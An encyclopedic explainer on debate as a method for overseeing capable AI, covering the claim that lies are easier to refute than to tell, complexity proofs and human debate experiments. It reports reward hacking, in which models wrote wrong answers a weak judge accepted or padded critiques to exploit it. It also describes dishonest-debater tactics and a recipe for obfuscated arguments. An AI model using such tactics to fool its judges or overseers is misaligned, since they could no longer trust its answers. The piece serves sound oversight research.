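# Refuting versus supporting claims in AI debate: whether lies are easier to refute than to tell

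## What debate assumes about refuting and supporting a claim

Debate is a proposed method for scalable oversight, the problem of how people or programs can check the work of artificial intelligence (AI) systems more capable than they are. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it at the AI company OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue over the answer to a question, and a judge, who knows less than either of them, picks the winner. The method relies on refutation, in which the honest debater, who argues for the true answer, shows the judge that the dishonest debater's claim is false or that the argument for it fails. Support, which means giving reasons or evidence for one's own claim, may not be enough, because a skilled liar can offer reasons too. It therefore matters in practice whether debaters refute an opponent as readily as they support themselves, and mathematicians,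 psychologists and machine learning researchers have all produced evidence on this question.

### Why overseers may be unable to check answers directly

Developers commonly train a language model by having people, or another model, rate its answers and then rewarding the highly rated ones. This works as long as the rater can recognize a good answer. For some tasks, such as labeling a photograph, a person can show the machine what to do. For others, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip, the person cannot perform the task but can recognize success. Irving and colleagues were concerned with harder tasks, where an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. A second system could point out the flaw, but its criticism may also be mistaken in a way the person cannot see, so someone has to answer the criticism. Continuing this exchange of criticism and reply leads to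 debate.

According to *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), people fall short as raters because of bias, missing expertise (a malpractice question may require knowledge of both medicine and law) and limited capacity, as when the task is to design the best transit system. OpenAI's blog post *AI safety via debate* (2018) gives the example of an agent coordinating many industrial robots. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) state the more general requirement that oversight must stay reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning it assesses.

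In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on competition-style mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. The judge was given only the problem and the proposed solution. As training went on, the reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell, because the model was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With a critic added to argue against each solution, the judge's verdicts tracked correctness for much longer.

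### The debate game

The basic game of Irving and colleagues has two debaters, Alice and Bob, and runs as follows.

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who won.
5. The winner gains what the loser loses, which makes the game zero-sum, and each debater tries to maximize its own chance of winning.

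The judge follows an instruction in ordinary language, such as to favor "the agent who said the most useful true thing." Debaters learn by self-play, in which a model competes against copies of itself. This keeps the two sides evenly matched. If Alice were much stronger, she might tell lies that Bob could not refute. Irving and colleagues also feared that debaters who had become honest would forget how to expose lies. After training, users need only the answer from step 2, because the prospect of a debate is supposed to have already shaped it.

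Debaters in this game never have to lie, because they choose their own answers instead of being assigned a side, as lawyers and competitive debaters are. A debater can also win by pointing out a flaw in just one of the opponent's several arguments, whereas competitive debaters lose credit for leaving arguments unanswered. Irving and colleagues need this rule to keep debates short, because it lets a single line of dispute stand in for the whole tree of possible arguments. They concede that judges may find the rule unnatural. After seeing one misleading point refuted, a judge may still believe another that is more emotionally convincing.

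### The vacation example

Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where the judge should go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. A counterargument is any argument against an opponent's claim, whether or not it succeeds. Bob's answer already works as one, though neither debater has given a reason, because the judge can compare the two places and Bali sounds warmer. Alice then makes a counterargument against Bali by saying that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. This is a rebuttal, meaning a reply to a counterargument that restores one's own claim.

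By this point the judge has leaned toward Bali, then Alaska, then Bali again. Because the judge can change sides like this, the debate continues until one debater no longer expects any further statement to change the judge's mind and resigns, even if the judge feels sure earlier. Switching answers does not help a debater. If Alice responds to "Bali" by proposing Hawaii, she loses, because Bali was a sufficient counterargument to Alaska.

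Neither debater in this version offers any support, but the later version in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* includes some. The debater for Alaska objects that Bali is way too hot (a counterargument), and the debater for Bali replies that the judge prefers too hot to too cold (a rebuttal). The debater for Alaska then says that Alaska is pleasantly warm in the summer, which is support. The debater for Bali answers that it is January. This counterargument succeeds, so it is a refutation. It doesn't dispute that Alaska is warm in the summer, but it shows that this is no reason to go now.

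The passport exchange also shows that a rebuttal can require skill at refuting. If the judge leaves in two months, Alice's passport point is a false objection, one that alleges a flaw where there is none, and Bob has to refute it to save a good answer. If the judge leaves on Friday, Alice is right and Bob's reply is misleading. Bob says the same thing in both cases, so the judge cannot tell which debater is honest from the kind of move alone.

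### The central claim and two claims that resemble it

Irving and colleagues base the usefulness of debate on one claim: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They say that whether this is true in any particular setting is an empirical question. If it is, they hope that at equilibrium, where neither debater can do better by changing strategy alone, both will tell the truth as convincingly as they can. A debater who expects the opponent to expose a lie has a better chance of winning with the truth.

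The assumption compares two opponents, one trying to get a lie past the judge and the other trying to stop it. How hard each task is depends partly on the judge, and later in the paper the assumption is that lying is harder than arguing against a lie "given a human judge."

A different claim is that refuting is as easy as supporting. This compares two tasks for the same debater, and it can be false while the central claim is true. A student may find it far harder to refute a classmate's essay than to defend her own, and still refute false essays often enough that they fail. The central claim can also be false while this one is true, if debaters refute as well as they support but liars are even more skillful. Evidence that people or models are weak at refutation is therefore a reason to worry about debate, but it does not disprove the central claim.

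The other claim is that criticizing an answer is easier than constructing one. This is plausible for many mathematical problems, where checking a solution takes less work than discovering it, but less plausible elsewhere. *cat belling problems*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites the programmer Joel Spolsky's remark that code is harder to read than to write, and adds that an AI system might write a program with harmful side effects chosen to escape notice.

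A judge may gain nothing from criticism even where criticizing is the easier task. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge on programming and logic puzzles. Debate helped where the critic could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could alone. The gap between a model's ability to solve problems and its ability to check solutions did not predict where debate helped. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are few, but the reasoning does not depend on the sample, because a critic that sees no more than the judge has little to add, however easy it finds criticism.

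### What an effective refutation needs

A false claim fails in front of a judge only if a refutation exists, the opposing debater finds it and uses it, and the judge accepts it. Different kinds of evidence are relevant to each condition.

Whether a refutation exists for a lie is mostly a mathematical question, and proofs about ideal debaters show that one does for large classes of problems. It also depends on what the judge can check. If only the debaters see a coin land, no statement can refute a lie about how it landed. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) contrasts solving a system of equations with questions such as which restaurant or immigration policy to choose, where misleading arguments may let a compelling lie defeat the correct answer.

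Debaters may be unable to find a refutation even when one exists. *Debate update*, an account of experiments with human debaters, describes how a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, meaning a long argument with a false conclusion and a few flawed steps that neither debater can locate. Against such an argument, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the opponent can do no better than guess at random where the flaw lies. Theory about debaters with limited computing power bears on whether debaters can find refutations, and so do tests in which researchers know where the errors are and count how many a person or model finds.

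Transcripts can help show whether debaters use what they find. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had people debate questions about short stories that the judge could not read, and examined the debates that ended in a wrong verdict. In 21% of those debates, they noted that a debater failed to respond to the other side. In 46%, the honest debater did not present important evidence when it was needed, though this category includes both debaters who never noticed the evidence and debaters who noticed it but left it out. The percentages are rough because there were only about two dozen wrong verdicts.

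The judge can also miss a good refutation. In 38% of the same wrong verdicts, the judge missed a clear argument from the honest debater. An informal debate between experts at OpenAI failed for a related reason. A layperson who was present throughout believed the liar because of a misunderstanding about the question, which the honest debater never corrected because they were unaware of it. Researchers can measure acceptance by comparing a judge's verdicts before and after a debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports gains for human judges and mixed results for models. In one setting, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 as a judge from about 85% to 90%, while the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4 went from 85% to 79%, a drop that was not statistically significant. Elasky and colleagues found that in the two pairings where debate did not help,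 judges tended to summarize the critic's objection as testimony instead of checking it.

These four conditions concern only false claims, but debate also needs true claims to be harder to attack successfully than false ones. Michael and colleagues restate the hypothesis of Irving and colleagues in this form, as "lies are easier to refute than the truth." A stylized model shows why this matters. One debater gives an answer, the other attacks it, and the judge rejects the answer if the attack succeeds. Let *p* be the probability that an attack on a false answer succeeds, and *q* the probability that an attack on a true answer succeeds. A false answer survives with probability 1 − *p* and a true one with probability 1 − *q*, so honesty is the better strategy only if *p* is greater than *q*. The four conditions together determine *p*. If each holds with probability 0.9, given the ones before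 it, *p* is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. Honesty is then much the better strategy if *q* is 0.1, but lying is better if *q* is 0.7, even though the honest side refutes most lies. The model leaves out much, including the chance that a false answer sounds better than the true one before anybody attacks it.

The central claim gives some protection against false objections, since a false objection is itself a kind of lie and the honest debater may be able to refute it. But the debater needs a turn in which to do so, and the rebuttal has to meet the same four conditions. Evidence on *q* comes from counting how often judges reject correct answers after hearing an attack, and so far it is mixed. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs without word limits, the critic's output grew longer until it won on almost all problems by exploiting the judge's preference for length. The model had started training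 with close to two thirds of its answers correct, so presumably many of those wins were over correct solutions. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain real errors. In the three pairings where debate helped in Elasky and colleagues' study, judges endorsed wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often, while their rejection of correct answers stayed roughly flat. These critics were free to agree with an answer and had not been trained to win, which may account for the difference.

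### Consultancy as a comparison

High accuracy after a debate does not by itself show that having an opponent helped. Debate is therefore usually compared with consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced. In consultancy, a single adviser, who may be arguing for a false answer, talks to the judge without an opponent. Michael and colleagues randomly assigned each consultant one of two answers to defend, so half argued for the wrong one. The judge could ask questions and decide when to stop, and the consultant had twice the usual space per turn, to match the combined space of two debaters. Judges reached the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. In 52% of the consultancies where the judge chose the wrong answer, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant, and there was no opponent to point out the omission. *Human-LLM Deliberation as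 Interactive Proof* (2026) describes the same advantage for debate across three sets of experiments with human and model judges.

It is less clear how much of this advantage comes from refutation. The judge in these debates always hears someone argue for the correct answer, but in half of the consultancies no one does. The second debater therefore adds support for the correct answer as well as an attack on the wrong one. Consultancy may also be an artificially weak baseline, because it makes advisers defend answers they would not have chosen.

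Elasky and colleagues' design partly addresses both concerns. Their consultant argues for an answer it produced itself, and their critic only agrees or disagrees with that answer, without proposing a rival one. Debate still improved the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones in three of the five pairings. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and removing the later rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

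## Proofs about ideal debaters

Suppose a contractor claims that all 1,000 bolts in a bridge are sound. To support the claim, she has to show that every one is, but an opponent can refute it by showing the judge one loose bolt. A long chain of reasoning, such as a mathematical proof, also fails if any one of its steps is wrong. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) analyzed a procedure called cross-examination, in which one debater writes out every step of a computation and the other either accepts it or points to a wrong step. The judge checks only that step. For an input of one million bits, they estimate that the judge has to look up about 20 bits.

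One false step in an argument refutes the claim that every step is sound, but it does not always refute the conclusion. How many flaws a refutation needs depends on how the argument combines its parts. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that counts as true if most of the published papers on a subject correctly support it. If Alice says that 50 out of 99 papers do, one bad paper overturns her majority. If she says that 66 do, Bob needs 17 bad ones, but he may find each one more easily. If Alice's overall claim is false, at least 17 of her 66 papers are bad, so a paper he picks at random has at least a one in four chance of being bad. In the first case he may have to check all 50, because only one of them may be bad.

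Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point when an argument adds up many pieces of weak evidence. An opponent could then attack a weak point only if the debater had overstated it. They add that people often find such arguments hard to judge.

### Claims that are easier to support than to refute

Claims of the form "there is an example" are instead easier to support than to refute. Suppose six parcels weigh 14, 23, 31, 42, 57 and 68 kilograms. Alice can support the claim that some of them total exactly 96 kilograms by naming three parcels (23, 31 and 42). The claim that some of them total exactly 100 kilograms is false, but to refute it Bob has to rule out all 63 possible selections. He can take shortcuts, such as pointing out that any four or more parcels weigh at least 110 kilograms, but 41 smaller selections remain. With 60 parcels there are more than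 a billion billion selections.

The philosopher Karl Popper built his account of science on a similar asymmetry. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he objected to the view that a scientific claim must be verifiable to be meaningful. That view admits "unicorns exist," which nobody can definitively refute, because a unicorn may always be somewhere nobody has looked. It excludes "all swans are white," which nobody can conclusively verify, although one black swan would refute it.

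Computer scientists study a finite version of this asymmetry. They treat a procedure as practical, roughly, if it runs in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every correct "yes" has short evidence that a practical procedure can check. The parcel question belongs to NP, because anyone can add up the weights of a proposed selection. Co-NP is the class for which every correct "no" has short evidence of this kind. Most computer scientists believe the two classes differ, though nobody has proved it. If they differ, no system of short, checkable refutations covers every false claim about parcels.

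The asymmetry comes from the form of the claim, and liars can exploit it as easily as honest debaters can. A liar might therefore prefer claims that something exists. In a debate, however, Bob doesn't have to rule out every selection himself, because he can ask Alice which parcels she means. If she names some, the judge adds up their weights. If she can't name any, and would have found a correct selection if one existed, the judge can conclude that there is none.

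### Optimal debate and PSPACE

Irving and colleagues prove a theorem about this exchange. They replace the human judge with a polynomial-time procedure *H*, which reads the question *q* and the debaters' statements and outputs yes or no. Alice argues for yes and Bob for no. Which questions the judge can settle depends on how many statements the debaters make. In the formulas below, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for all."

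| Statements | Formula | Class | Questions in the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | *H*(*q*) | P | Those a polynomial-time procedure can answer directly |
| One, by Alice | ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*) | NP | Those where every correct "yes" has short, checkable evidence |
| Two | ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) | Σ₂P | Those that ask whether some *x* survives every objection *y* |
| A number that grows polynomially with the question | ∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) | PSPACE | Those a computer can answer with polynomial memory, however long it takes |

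Alice chooses a value for each "there is," and Bob chooses one for each "for all." In the vacation example, Alice claims that there is a destination *x* that the judge would prefer to every rival *y*. She names *x*, Bob names the rival most likely to beat it, and the judge compares the two. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can only compare pairs of places can identify the best of any number of them.

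If Alice's claim is false, then no *x* survives every *y*. In other words, for every *x* there is a *y* that defeats it, so Bob has a winning reply to anything Alice says first. The same reasoning applies to longer formulas. For ideal debaters, then, every false answer to a question of this kind has a refutation, but the refutation may have to be a plan for replying to whatever the opponent says rather than a single statement.

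Irving and colleagues proved that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate with polynomially many statements gives the right answer. The proof is short because computer scientists already knew that every PSPACE problem can be written as an alternating formula like the one in the last row, and the debaters play out that formula. PSPACE problems include simulating a physical process for an exponential number of steps and playing perfectly in a version of the board game Go with a limit on turns.

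A short debate can settle a question about a long process by repeatedly halving the part in dispute. Alice states what the process looks like at its midpoint, and Bob chooses the half that he thinks contains an error. Alice then does the same for the midpoint of that half, and so on. Ten rounds narrow a dispute over 1,024 steps to a single step, which the judge can check. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) notes that many classical proofs about PSPACE use the same idea.

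### Counting primes by debate

Irving and colleagues illustrate the method with the number of primes in a range. Listing six primes shows that there are at least six between 1 and 16, but showing that there are exactly six also requires ruling out the other ten numbers. In the debate, neither side has to rule out all ten for the judge.

Suppose Alice falsely says there are seven. She must also give a count for each half of the range, and her two counts must add up to seven or the judge rejects them immediately. Because the total is false, at least one of the two counts must be false too. Bob picks a half with a false count, and Alice has to split it in the same way.

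| Range | Alice's count | True count | Alice's counts for the two halves | Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 6 | 4 and 3 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 | 2 and 1 | 9–12 |
| 9–12 | 2 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 9–10 |
| 9–10 | 1 | 0 | 1 and 0 | 9 |

Alice is now committed to the claim that 9 is prime. The judge sees that 9 is 3 × 3, so Alice loses. Different lies in the middle rounds would have led to a different number, but she would still have lost. If she had truthfully said six and split every range correctly, Bob would have ended up challenging a number she was right about.

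The judge has done four additions and checked one number. Doubling the range adds only one round, so a range of about a billion numbers takes 30 rounds. Bob's work grows much faster, because in each round he has to know which of Alice's counts is false.

### What the proof assumes

The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and so always find a winning reply if one exists. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, object that a debater may be unable to find a winning strategy even when there is one. They doubt that even very advanced AI systems will solve the hardest cases of NP problems, let alone PSPACE problems. Obfuscated arguments are a practical form of this difficulty. Irving and colleagues themselves call the result an analogy and do not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE.

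The judge must check single steps without error. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never studied. The debaters narrow their dispute to one inference, such as the claim that an object is unique because it is the left adjoint of something unique and left adjoints are unique. A person can check this logic without knowing what a left adjoint is, but Irving and colleagues say they do not know whether people can do so reliably. People also tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. A debate follows only one line of argument, so it may never reach a premise that both debaters accept but the judge does not.

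Even occasional errors by the judge may cause many more mistakes during training. Lechner and colleagues studied debaters who have to learn from the verdicts which arguments the judge accepts. For any fixed number *d*, they constructed problems on which the best learner makes *d* mistakes if the judge is always right, but on which *k* wrong verdicts force every learner to make a number of mistakes that grows in proportion to *d* times *k*. This is a worst case, so wrong verdicts may cause fewer mistakes on ordinary questions. Learning from debate lacks a guarantee available in standard online learning, where the learner sees the correct labels with some errors mixed in and its error rate can eventually fall to the rate of errors in the labels.

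Debaters must also stand by what they have said. If Alice could move her extra prime to 1–8 after Bob challenged the range 9–16, she would avoid refutation. In the long-proof example, a debater who claims that Lemma 23.8 contains the *first* mistake cannot then reject earlier results without contradicting that claim. In an experiment with images of digits, liars did much better when they could change their story.

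The halving method also requires that a false result contain a false step. This requirement fails for processes that involve chance. If Alice says that a fair coin landed heads 100 times in a row, each toss is plausible by itself, and Bob cannot point to one that is wrong. Irving and colleagues note that an honest debater could sometimes expose the false claim by citing an implausible statistic, such as the share of heads, but they do not think a revealing statistic always exists.

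### A simpler model in which truth can lose

In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Vojtěch Kovařík and Ryan Carey studied what happens when the judge has limited patience. Their model describes the world as a list of features and treats a question as a function of those features. Both debaters know every feature. Each debater gives an answer between 0 and 1, then reveals one feature in each of *N* turns. The judge updates its estimate correctly on the revealed features but ignores the possibility that the debaters chose them selectively. A debater scores higher when its answer is closer to the judge's final estimate and its opponent's is further away. Debaters cannot lie about features, because Kovařík and Carey assume that the opponent would expose such a lie and the judge would punish it.

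The honest debater wins in this model if the answer depends on at most *N* features, because they can reveal all of them whatever the opponent does. Suppose the question is whether all ten bolts in a small frame are sound. They are, but as far as the judge knows, each is equally likely to be sound or loose. With ten turns, the honest debater can show the judge every bolt and win.

With two turns, the honest debater loses. Showing two sound bolts raises the judge's probability that all ten are sound from 1 in 1,024 to only 1 in 256. The dishonest debater can use its turns to discuss something irrelevant, such as the color of the paint. It wins without refuting anything, because the true claim takes longer to support than the debate allows.

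This failure depends on the model's narrow rules. If the dishonest debater had to say which bolt was loose, the judge could check that bolt and the honest debater would win after one exchange. Kovařík and Carey leave out such claims for simplicity, but consider the claims and the commitments they create critical to the success of debate. The prime-counting debate works because Alice has to make such claims in every round.

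A dishonest debater can also stall. Suppose it reveals that the supplier once shipped a faulty batch of bolts. This is true, but the builder returned the batch, and the honest debater has to use a turn to reveal that. Kovařík and Carey show that one misleading fact can take *k* further facts to explain away. A debater with few turns may then run out of time even though it has a good rebuttal to every point. This matters for comparing support with refutation, because here the attack takes little effort and the honest side has to do the work of answering it.

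In other cases the judge's view keeps reversing until the last turn. If the question is whether the number of loose bolts is odd or even, a judge who expects loose bolts to be rare will confidently switch answers each time a debater reveals another one. Kovařík and Carey propose a warning sign based on such cases. If it matters a lot which debater speaks last, the debate is probably not tracking the truth well.

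### Whether every bad argument has an explainable flaw

In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Abram Demski argues for debate differently, starting from a judge whom clever arguments can mislead. He calls an explanation that defeats a proposal or argument a "defeater." Stuart Armstrong had earlier suggested that if an outcome is terrible by a person's own values, someone could always explain to that person why. Demski thinks this is reasonable, since it is hard to see what it would mean to violate someone's values in a way nobody could explain to them, but not clearly true.

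An AI system trained only to produce defeaters might learn to argue persuasively against anything. Demski therefore extends the assumption to defeaters. Every bad argument has an explanation of why it is bad, and so does every bad objection, every bad reply to an objection, and so on.

He proposes a game in which the judge scores each statement as it comes, assuming that nobody will answer it. A debater gains 1 point for a statement that seems to defeat the previous one, and the debater who made the previous one loses 2. In his example, someone has found $100 and one system recommends buying a kitten. The other system objects that the person may have to move to an apartment that does not allow pets. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten, and the second concedes. The second system loses no more points by conceding, but it could lose another 2 by making a false objection. If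 the penalty were only 1 point, a debater who was behind might as well try a false objection, because the debate could end before the opponent replied.

The same penalty can discourage true objections. Let *a* be the probability that a true objection convinces the judge, and *b* the probability that the opponent then defeats it with a false reply. Ignoring later rounds, objecting is worth *a* − 2*b* points on average. If *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.3, the debater gains 0.3 points by objecting. If *b* is 0.5, it loses 0.1 points, so it has no incentive to challenge the lie even when it has found a refutation.

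Rohin Shah raised this problem in the comments on Demski's essay. The first debater could lie, and the second might concede for fear that a false reply would defeat its honest objection. Shah argued more broadly that if true arguments also have convincing defeaters, nothing in the game distinguishes honesty from dishonesty, and no scoring rule can make honesty the only equilibrium. So even if every bad argument has a defeater, at least some good arguments must have none that would convince the judge.

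Demski also doubts that his version of debate reaches PSPACE. In the prime-counting debate, the judge accepts Alice's count for 1–8 without checking it because Bob did not challenge it. Demski finds it strange to ask a human judge to trust large claims like this. His judge assesses each statement on its merits, which he thinks gives debate only the power of NP, with later rounds correcting the judge's mistakes. Shah replied that the PSPACE result was only meant to give a sense of how far debate could extend a judge's abilities, and that nobody took it as proof of safety on messy questions.

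Demski accepted much of Shah's criticism and conceded that he had not given a strong argument for his scoring rule. He still suspects that a sufficiently intelligent opponent could find a convincing defeater for any claim, true or false. His remaining hope is that false defeaters are much harder to find than honest ones, so that training might lead debaters to honesty first.

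## Debaters with limited computing power and flaws they cannot find

Whether false objections are harder to find than true ones depends on how well debaters search. The PSPACE theorem doesn't cover this because it assumes debaters have unlimited computing power. In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI began testing debate with people, whose computing power is limited. The team found rules to counter most of the tricks that dishonest debaters tried, but none that worked against long arguments whose flaw nobody could locate. Since then, theorists have looked for debate rules under which an honest debater can win without finding the flaw.

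### Physics debates between people

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe the early debates in *Writeup*. One debater argued honestly for the correct answer, while the other argued for a clearly worse one. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require understanding rather than calculation. In one puzzle, an ice cube with a large air bubble in it floats in water. When the cube melts, does the water level fall, stay the same or rise?

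The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after reading a debate for at most ten minutes. They chose this high target because honesty has a systematic advantage in theory, and they wanted to see it clearly.

The first debates were in free text and did not work reliably, even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. A dishonest debater could ignore a question, pretend not to understand it, or reply with another question. In a debate about an iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice varied in density. The dishonest debater asked what "varying" meant and demanded an explanation of something else.

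Dishonest debaters often broke a problem down in a misleading way and then made claims that were each true. Barnes and colleagues had the impression, which they did not measure, that debates went worse when the honest debater could only attack such a case than when the honest debater built a case. This suggests that refutation alone may serve an honest debater poorly. They changed the rules so that both debaters, at the same time, had to support their own answer and attack the other's.

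### Rules against dishonest tactics

Under the new rules, each debater supports an answer with two to four claims, in at most 250 characters, and objects to the opponent's claims within the same limit. The opponent may concede an objection or challenge it. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate. To make the test demanding, the team let the dishonest debater choose which challenged objection to pursue.

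*Debate update*, by Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano, lists further tactics and the rules they introduced in response.

| Dishonest tactic | Rule |
|---|---|
| Evading questions and steering away from weak points | Each round narrows the debate to one disputed claim |
| Making true claims with a misleading overall implication | Debaters can also dispute which answer the claims favor |
| Changing what an ambiguous statement meant | Debaters can cross-examine each other |
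| Raising the same question repeatedly so that the debate never ends | A debater must give up some of their score to choose where the debate goes next |
| Claiming too much certainty | Debaters earn points for accurate probabilities, not for wins |

Cross-examination works by saving a copy of a debater when it makes a statement. Suppose the dishonest debater says that "the ice" is far less dense than water. This is true of the ice and its bubble together, but false of the frozen water alone. Later, the opponent can ask the copy which it meant. The copy has not seen the rest of the debate, so it cannot pick the more convenient meaning. If its answer conflicts with what the debater now says, the opponent can quote it to the judge. People cannot be copied, so in the human debates a teammate who had read only up to the disputed statement answered instead. The cross-examination that Brown-Cohen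 and colleagues analyzed is a simpler procedure with the same name.

The scoring rule also addresses a different problem, overconfidence. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true, a debater who reports 99.99% will look more accurate than an honest one who reports 98% in 98 cases out of 100. With a logarithmic score, the overconfident debater scores about 0.02 points more than the honest one in each of those cases but about 5.3 points less in each of the other two, so the honest debater scores higher on average.

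### Obfuscated arguments

None of these changes stopped obfuscated arguments, because an argument still counted as correct unless the opponent could show what was wrong with it. Reversing this rule would not help, because the dishonest debater could then dismiss any long honest argument by insisting it must contain a mistake somewhere.

Barnes and Christiano give a recipe for building an obfuscated argument.

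1. Start with an answer to defend, whether or not it is true.
2. Choose a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. It should sound like something an honest debater would say, and it should be substantial enough to support the answer even if it is false.
3. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer.
4. Repeat the procedure many times.

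By the end, the debater is either defending something true or has collected many false assumptions, which make a false conclusion easy to defend.

The recipe has an exact version in logic. Suppose both debaters know that a statement *F* is false. The dishonest debater picks a statement *A* that neither of them can settle, then claims that *A* is true and that if *A* is true, *F* is true. The first claim is false if *A* is false, and the second is false if *A* is true, so exactly one of them is false, but nobody can tell which. The debater can split each claim in the same way, giving four claims of which one is false, then eight. Ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 claims, only one of which is false.

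Suppose a judge is checking an argument with 1,000 steps, all of them necessary, and either every step is true or exactly one is false. If the judge checks *k* steps at random, the chance of finding a false one is *k*/1,000. So 50 checks expose a false argument 5% of the time, and otherwise find nothing wrong, as they would in a sound argument. A judge who starts out 50% confident that the argument is sound would be only about 51% confident after 50 checks that found nothing wrong, and would need 900 such checks to reach 91%. If the conclusion instead fails only when at least 100 steps are false, 50 checks of a false argument would find a false step more than 99% of the time.

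The honest debater's best reply to the 1,000-step argument is that each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being false, which sounds like a weak objection. The physics debates had a similar problem. Barnes and Christiano started writing out honest arguments for two of the puzzles, and each had around 30 claims before it was half finished. On the most detailed claims, the largest gap between the debaters' probabilities was about 100% against 96%. Judges often had to be at least 99% confident in a claim to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

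### The RSA-2048 example

Barnes and Christiano also give an example from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that nobody has publicly factored. Computers can quickly show that such a number is not prime, but there is no known practical way to find its factors. The honest debater says that RSA-2048 has smaller prime factors, cites a test that shows this, and gives a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks a number *X* and claims both that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and that it has none above *X*.

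The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but not which one. A debater who could always tell could keep narrowing the range until it contained only a factor, and so factor the number. The dishonest debater can likewise claim that some step in the honest proof must be wrong but that it is impossible to say which.

Barnes and Christiano do not think this lie would defeat debate. The honest debater could point out that checking the proof is much easier than factoring the number, so if nobody can find a mistake in the proof, there probably isn't one. The dishonest debater cannot say this about the search for factors. Barnes and Christiano worry more about cases where the honest and dishonest arguments look alike. As far as they could tell, they could build such a dishonest argument for every physics problem they had been studying.

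An expert may still sense that an argument is suspicious, and the debaters could then debate whether it is. But the expert's reasons may come from having solved many similar problems, and a judge without that experience cannot check them. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists a solution to obfuscated arguments among the requirements of its case for debate.

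Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough for debaters to search, or robust enough that its conclusion would fail only if many steps were false. They believe that many important decisions have no supporting argument of either kind. In complexity theory terms, limiting debaters to polynomial time reduces the class of problems debate can decide from PSPACE to MA, which is roughly NP with a checker that can use randomness.

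### Doubly-efficient debate

One response is to make debaters write out their whole argument in steps that people can judge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras, formalizes this idea. The method is doubly efficient because the debater with the correct solution needs little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, and the number of human judgments stays constant however long the computation is. To check a legal contract of any length, a person would read a small, fixed number of sentences. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, if checking a computation directly would take *T* human judgments, the honest debater needs a number of steps roughly proportional to *T* log *T*, even if the opponent uses far more.

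Holland and colleagues set out the version for human judgments that vary, where one person might answer yes to a question and another no.

1. Alice claims that a set of instructions, which may include questions for people to answer, would produce "yes" at least two-thirds of the time. Bob disputes this.
2. At each step, Alice states the probability that the result is 1 rather than 0, given the earlier results on which it depends.
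3. The debaters jointly produce a random number that neither controls, and use it with Alice's probability to set the result of the step.
4. Bob may accept the step or stop the debate and allege that Alice's probability is wrong.
5. If Bob stops the debate, the judge samples many human answers to the question at that step and compares their average with Alice's probability. Bob wins if the gap exceeds a set tolerance, and otherwise Alice wins.
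6. If Bob never stops the debate, the result of the last step is the verdict.

Bob cannot win just by claiming that there is a mistake somewhere, and Alice cannot hide a mistake in a step that Bob has no way to check.

The protocol also needs a stability condition, because Alice could push every probability slightly in her favor without exceeding the tolerance. Under this condition, if every probability in the human answers changes by at most ε, the probability of a final "yes" changes by at most *K* times ε. Suppose the instructions are to ask 1,000 people a question and return one answer chosen at random. *K* is then 1, because changing each person's probability of answering "yes" by 0.1 percentage points changes the probability of a final "yes" by at most 0.1 points. If the instructions are instead to determine whether the number of yeses is odd, the same changes can move the final probability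 by about 43 points.

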